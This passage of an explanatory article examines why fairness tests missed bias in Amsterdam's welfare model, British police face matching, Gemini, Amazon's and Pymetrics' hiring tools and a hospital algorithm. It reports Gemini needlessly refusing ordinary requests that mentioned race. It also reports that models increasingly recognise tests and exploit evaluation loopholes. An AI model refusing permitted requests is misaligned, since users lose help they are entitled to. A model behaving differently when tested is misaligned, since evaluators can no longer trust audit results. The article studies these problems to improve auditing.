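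The city could probably have found the new bias without affecting anyone. It had tested the original model on recent applications while caseworkers continued to make the decisions. Testing the corrected model the same way on new applications would have been slower, but would have shown whether the correction still worked. The city could also have compared the model with caseworkers, which was impossible in the pilot because the model had replaced their initial screening.

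Before the pilot, the city had found that its caseworkers were biased too, and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch people. The pilot's results therefore don't prove that the model was less fair than the process it replaced.

*Researchworthiness*, the project's entry in the Algorithm Register (the Dutch government's list of its algorithms), marks the model as out of use. It still includes the city's claim from before the pilot that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, but it does not report what the pilot found.

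### British police and a threshold that changed back

In Britain, the tests worked, but the police did not keep the resulting safeguard. Since 2014, police forces there have been able to compare a picture of a suspect with millions of custody photographs in the Police National Database. The first published test of this system by ethnic group seems to have been an evaluation by the National Physical Laboratory, which the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, published in December 2025.

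The laboratory measured how often the police would get a possible match when searching for someone who was not in the database. At a low threshold, this happened in 0.04% of searches for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

The *Guardian* and Liberty Investigates reported that police leaders had known about the bias since September 2024, when an earlier review by the laboratory found it. The National Police Chiefs' Council responded by raising the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The higher threshold also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the change a month later.

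The forces' concern was valid, because a higher threshold also removes some correct matches. But the fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many useful leads they lost, since it includes false matches as well as true ones. To judge the trade-off, the police would have needed to know how many of the lost matches would have helped to solve a crime, and how many innocent people they would have investigated.

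The Home Office says that trained staff check every possible match. This should catch many errors, but some will be hard to spot because the software puts forward people who look like the suspect. The Home Office also said it had bought a replacement algorithm, which showed no statistically significant bias in independent tests.

The test was available much earlier, since British police could have asked for one like NIST's in 2019.

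### Gemini's images and Amazon's recruiting tool

The Gemini case shows how a fix for one kind of bias can cause another problem. Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot in February 2024 and paused the generation of pictures of people about three weeks later. Users had asked for pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers or America's founding fathers and received racially varied groups. The chatbot also refused some ordinary requests that mentioned a person's race.

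Google's Prabhakar Raghavan said the company had tuned the product to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He also said the model had become more cautious than Google intended. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the problem came mostly from a lack of thorough testing. Google did not publish its pre-launch results, so outsiders can't tell whether testers missed the fault or reported it without effect.

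Gemini would probably have done well in a diversity audit that only counted who appeared in pictures of doctors or teachers. Testers could have found the fault without special equipment or access to the model by adding a few dozen requests about particular historical groups, along with requests that specified someone's race. Google restored Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people that August, at first for paying customers.

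Amazon's recruiting tool is the best-known case of a company catching a harm early. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had started building software in 2014 to rate job applicants from their résumés. The engineers trained it on ten years of past applications, most of them from men. By 2015 they had noticed that it did not rate candidates for technical jobs fairly. It penalised résumés containing the word "women's" and marked down graduates of two women's colleges.

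The engineers made the software neutral towards those terms but could not be sure it would not discriminate in other ways. Amazon closed the project by early 2017. Bommasani, in *Q&A* (Smith, 2026), describes the software as a tool that Amazon "almost deployed", but accounts of its use conflict. Reuters' sources said recruiters had looked at its recommendations but had not relied on them alone, while Amazon said its recruiters had never used it to evaluate candidates.

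Bias may not have been the only reason Amazon gave up on the software. According to Reuters, it also often recommended unqualified people, sometimes almost at random. The case is good evidence that an internal check can find discrimination, but weaker evidence that a company will abandon a profitable tool because it discriminates. The public learned about the project only because people who had worked on it spoke to a journalist.

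### The five cases compared

| System | What was the earlier test? | What did it find? | What appeared later? | Would an available test have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pymetrics | Impact ratios for past players | Launched models passed, according to the company | Adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of positions examined | Yes, soon after launch, using each position's real applicants |
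| Amsterdam | Wrong flags by group, on applications from 2021–22 | Bias against migrants, which the city largely corrected | More wrong flags for women and Dutch people | Probably, in a second trial without consequences |
| British police | No published test by ethnic group before use; a review in 2024 | Bias against women and Black people, among others | A safer threshold, which police soon abandoned | Yes, and the 2024 review did |
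| Gemini | Google has not published its tests | Unknown | Historically false pictures and needless refusals | Yes, with requests about particular groups |
| Amazon | Internal checks of ratings for technical jobs | Lower ratings for women | No known harm, because Amazon closed the project | Yes, and it did |

In most of these cases, the missing test would have been simple. Testers needed the right people, requests or jobs to test more than they needed a better formula. The British case is different because the police already had the result and still went back to the old threshold.

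### Testing the wrong unit

Like New York's pooled audits, Pymetrics' combined figures reveal little about any particular job. Bommasani and colleagues point out that when a tool has several customers, the city's guidance appears to call for auditors to merge the data without separating positions or even employers.

Some harms, however, cannot be seen by examining one position at a time. Pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so someone who applies to several of its customers is not reassessed each time. At least 42 of its models served more than one employer. Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of people who applied to four positions were not recommended for any of them, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. These rates were higher than they would have been if each decision were independent.

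The researchers compared this with the field experiment that used 83,000 fictitious applications to measure discrimination by name. In that experiment, repeated rejection was no more common than it would be if each decision were independent. The comparison is weak because the experimenters designed the résumés to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even a good screening system would reject some of them repeatedly.

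To estimate the effect, the researchers had pymetrics run a simulation with 939 applicants and 495 models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of the models. But applicants who chose among jobs similar to those they had really applied for would need about 25 applications to reduce their risk of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. Each employer could audit its own model without noticing this added risk.

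### When the people or the data change

Amsterdam trained its model on past investigations, more than half of which had been justified, but caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of the city's welfare recipients. Suppose a model flags 60% of applications that deserve investigation and 25% of those that do not. Among 1,000 past cases, half of them deserving investigation, it would flag 300 correctly and 125 wrongly. Among 1,000 new applications, only 70 of them deserving investigation, it would flag 42 correctly and about 230 wrongly. The share of wrong flags would rise from 29% to 85%, although the model's error rates had not changed.

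This kind of change can explain why Amsterdam's model flagged too many people, but it doesn't explain why the bias reversed. The figures in the Amsterdam table imply that about 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch ones in that data deserved investigation. Suppose a corrected model wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group. Because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants were blameless, the model would be flagging about 35% of blameless non-Dutch applicants, compared with 26% of blameless Dutch ones.

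If only 7% of new applicants in each group deserved investigation, and the error rates stayed the same, the model would wrongly flag about 32% of non-Dutch applicants and 25% of Dutch ones, bringing back the old bias. In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often, so something else must have changed, such as who applied or how investigators judged their cases. Lighthouse Reports also found the reversal hard to explain.

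Other research suggests that Amsterdam's experience was not unusual. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Frances Ding, Moritz Hardt and colleagues used census data to train models that predict outcomes such as whether someone earns more than $50,000. When they trained a model on data from one US state and tested it on data from another, both its accuracy and the gaps between racial groups could get better or worse. Adjusting the model to be fair in the first state did not guarantee fairness in the second.

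In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), a study mainly of chest X-rays, Yuzhe Yang, Haoran Zhang and colleagues reduced the gaps between demographic groups when models were tested on data similar to their training data. But the models that were fairest on those data were often not the fairest at other hospitals. Models that encoded less information about patients' demographic groups tended to do better in new places.

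These studies are a reason to test again wherever the users are different, not to give up on corrections. The conflict behind the COMPAS dispute rules out perfect equality on every measure, but a badly designed model can still improve on several of them at once. Lighthouse Reports' claim that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another is therefore too strong.

### Predicting the wrong thing

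A test can also use the wrong definition of success. The clearest example comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, which studied software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The hospitals wanted to help the sickest people, but the developers had trained the software to predict medical costs.

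Black patients cost less than equally sick White patients, partly because they had less access to care. The scores predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a fairness test based on costs would have shown little bias. But the researchers found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

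If the hospital had given equally sick patients the same chance of extra care, the Black share of those who qualified automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced their measure of bias by 84%. An auditor could have found the fault earlier by checking the scores against medical records the hospital already had.

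Hiring tools raise the same difficulty. Pymetrics trained its models to recognise people who resembled an employer's current staff. Sarah Bana, another of the researchers, told Smith that those workforces probably weren't very diverse. She also suggested that how people play the games may be a proxy for race. For example, a game that measures willingness to take risks may reflect how much money a player can afford to lose. The study did not test either explanation.

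### How people use the scores

A model's output affects people through the decisions that others make with it. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends evaluating the whole system, including its human decision-makers, as well as the model. The paper gives the example of court transcripts, where a speech-recognition error rate measured in a laboratory becomes more serious when a judge relies on the transcript.

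People may also follow the same advice more readily for one group than another. Alex Albright studied a law in Kentucky that recommended release without money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Judges overrode that recommendation more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar White defendants, a difference that testing the scores alone would not have revealed.

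The evidence from hiring is mixed. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which employers found better candidates by following an algorithm's recommendations, but also a study in which people using such recommendations made more discriminatory choices than people who decided without them. An employer can't predict from either result what its own recruiters will do. Pymetrics' customers, for example, could ask for a separate "highly recommended" category. If recruiters interviewed only those applicants, the impact ratio for interviews could be quite different from the one in the Pymetrics study.

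Auditors can test this part of the system before launch by giving real recruiters or officers the same cases with and without the software's advice. Such a trial costs more than running a model on stored data, and people may behave more carefully when they know someone is watching. But the trial would at least reveal a large difference between what the software recommends and what people do.

### Groups that nobody checked

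The city corrected Smart Check only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and that the correction widened the gap. The city had the data to compare parents with other applicants, so it could have noticed this.

Checking race and sex separately would also have been misleading for the British software, because almost all the false matches for Black people involved women. Pymetrics' auditors had agreed in advance not to examine combined groups, so they could not have found a similar pattern. Twitter's test of its cropping software likewise left out age and written language.

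Some groups are not measured because the company has no data about them. None of the pymetrics results show how deaf applicants like D.K., or people with other disabilities, fared in the games.

### When a model recognises the test

Testing before launch may also miss dangerous abilities in tools built on large language models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that reliable safety testing has become harder because models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

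Unlike its 2025 predecessor, the report does not cover bias, but the problem it warns about for other risks could also affect the name swaps that auditors use on hiring tools. Two identical résumés with different names are easy to recognise as a discrimination test, and a model might answer more carefully than in ordinary use. Pymetrics' older scoring models could not change their behaviour in this way, because they only turned game results into a score.

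Simple instructions not to discriminate had removed most bias from models in basic hiring tests. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks added realistic details, such as a company's name and culture and an instruction to accept only the best candidates, and found that interview rates then differed between groups by up to 12%. The models favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

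The experiment doesn't show that the models recognised the simpler test, since the extra details could have changed their answers for other reasons. Either way, an auditor of a résumé-ranking tool should use the employer's actual instructions and job description, mix the test résumés with real ones, and compare the results with what happens to applicants after launch.
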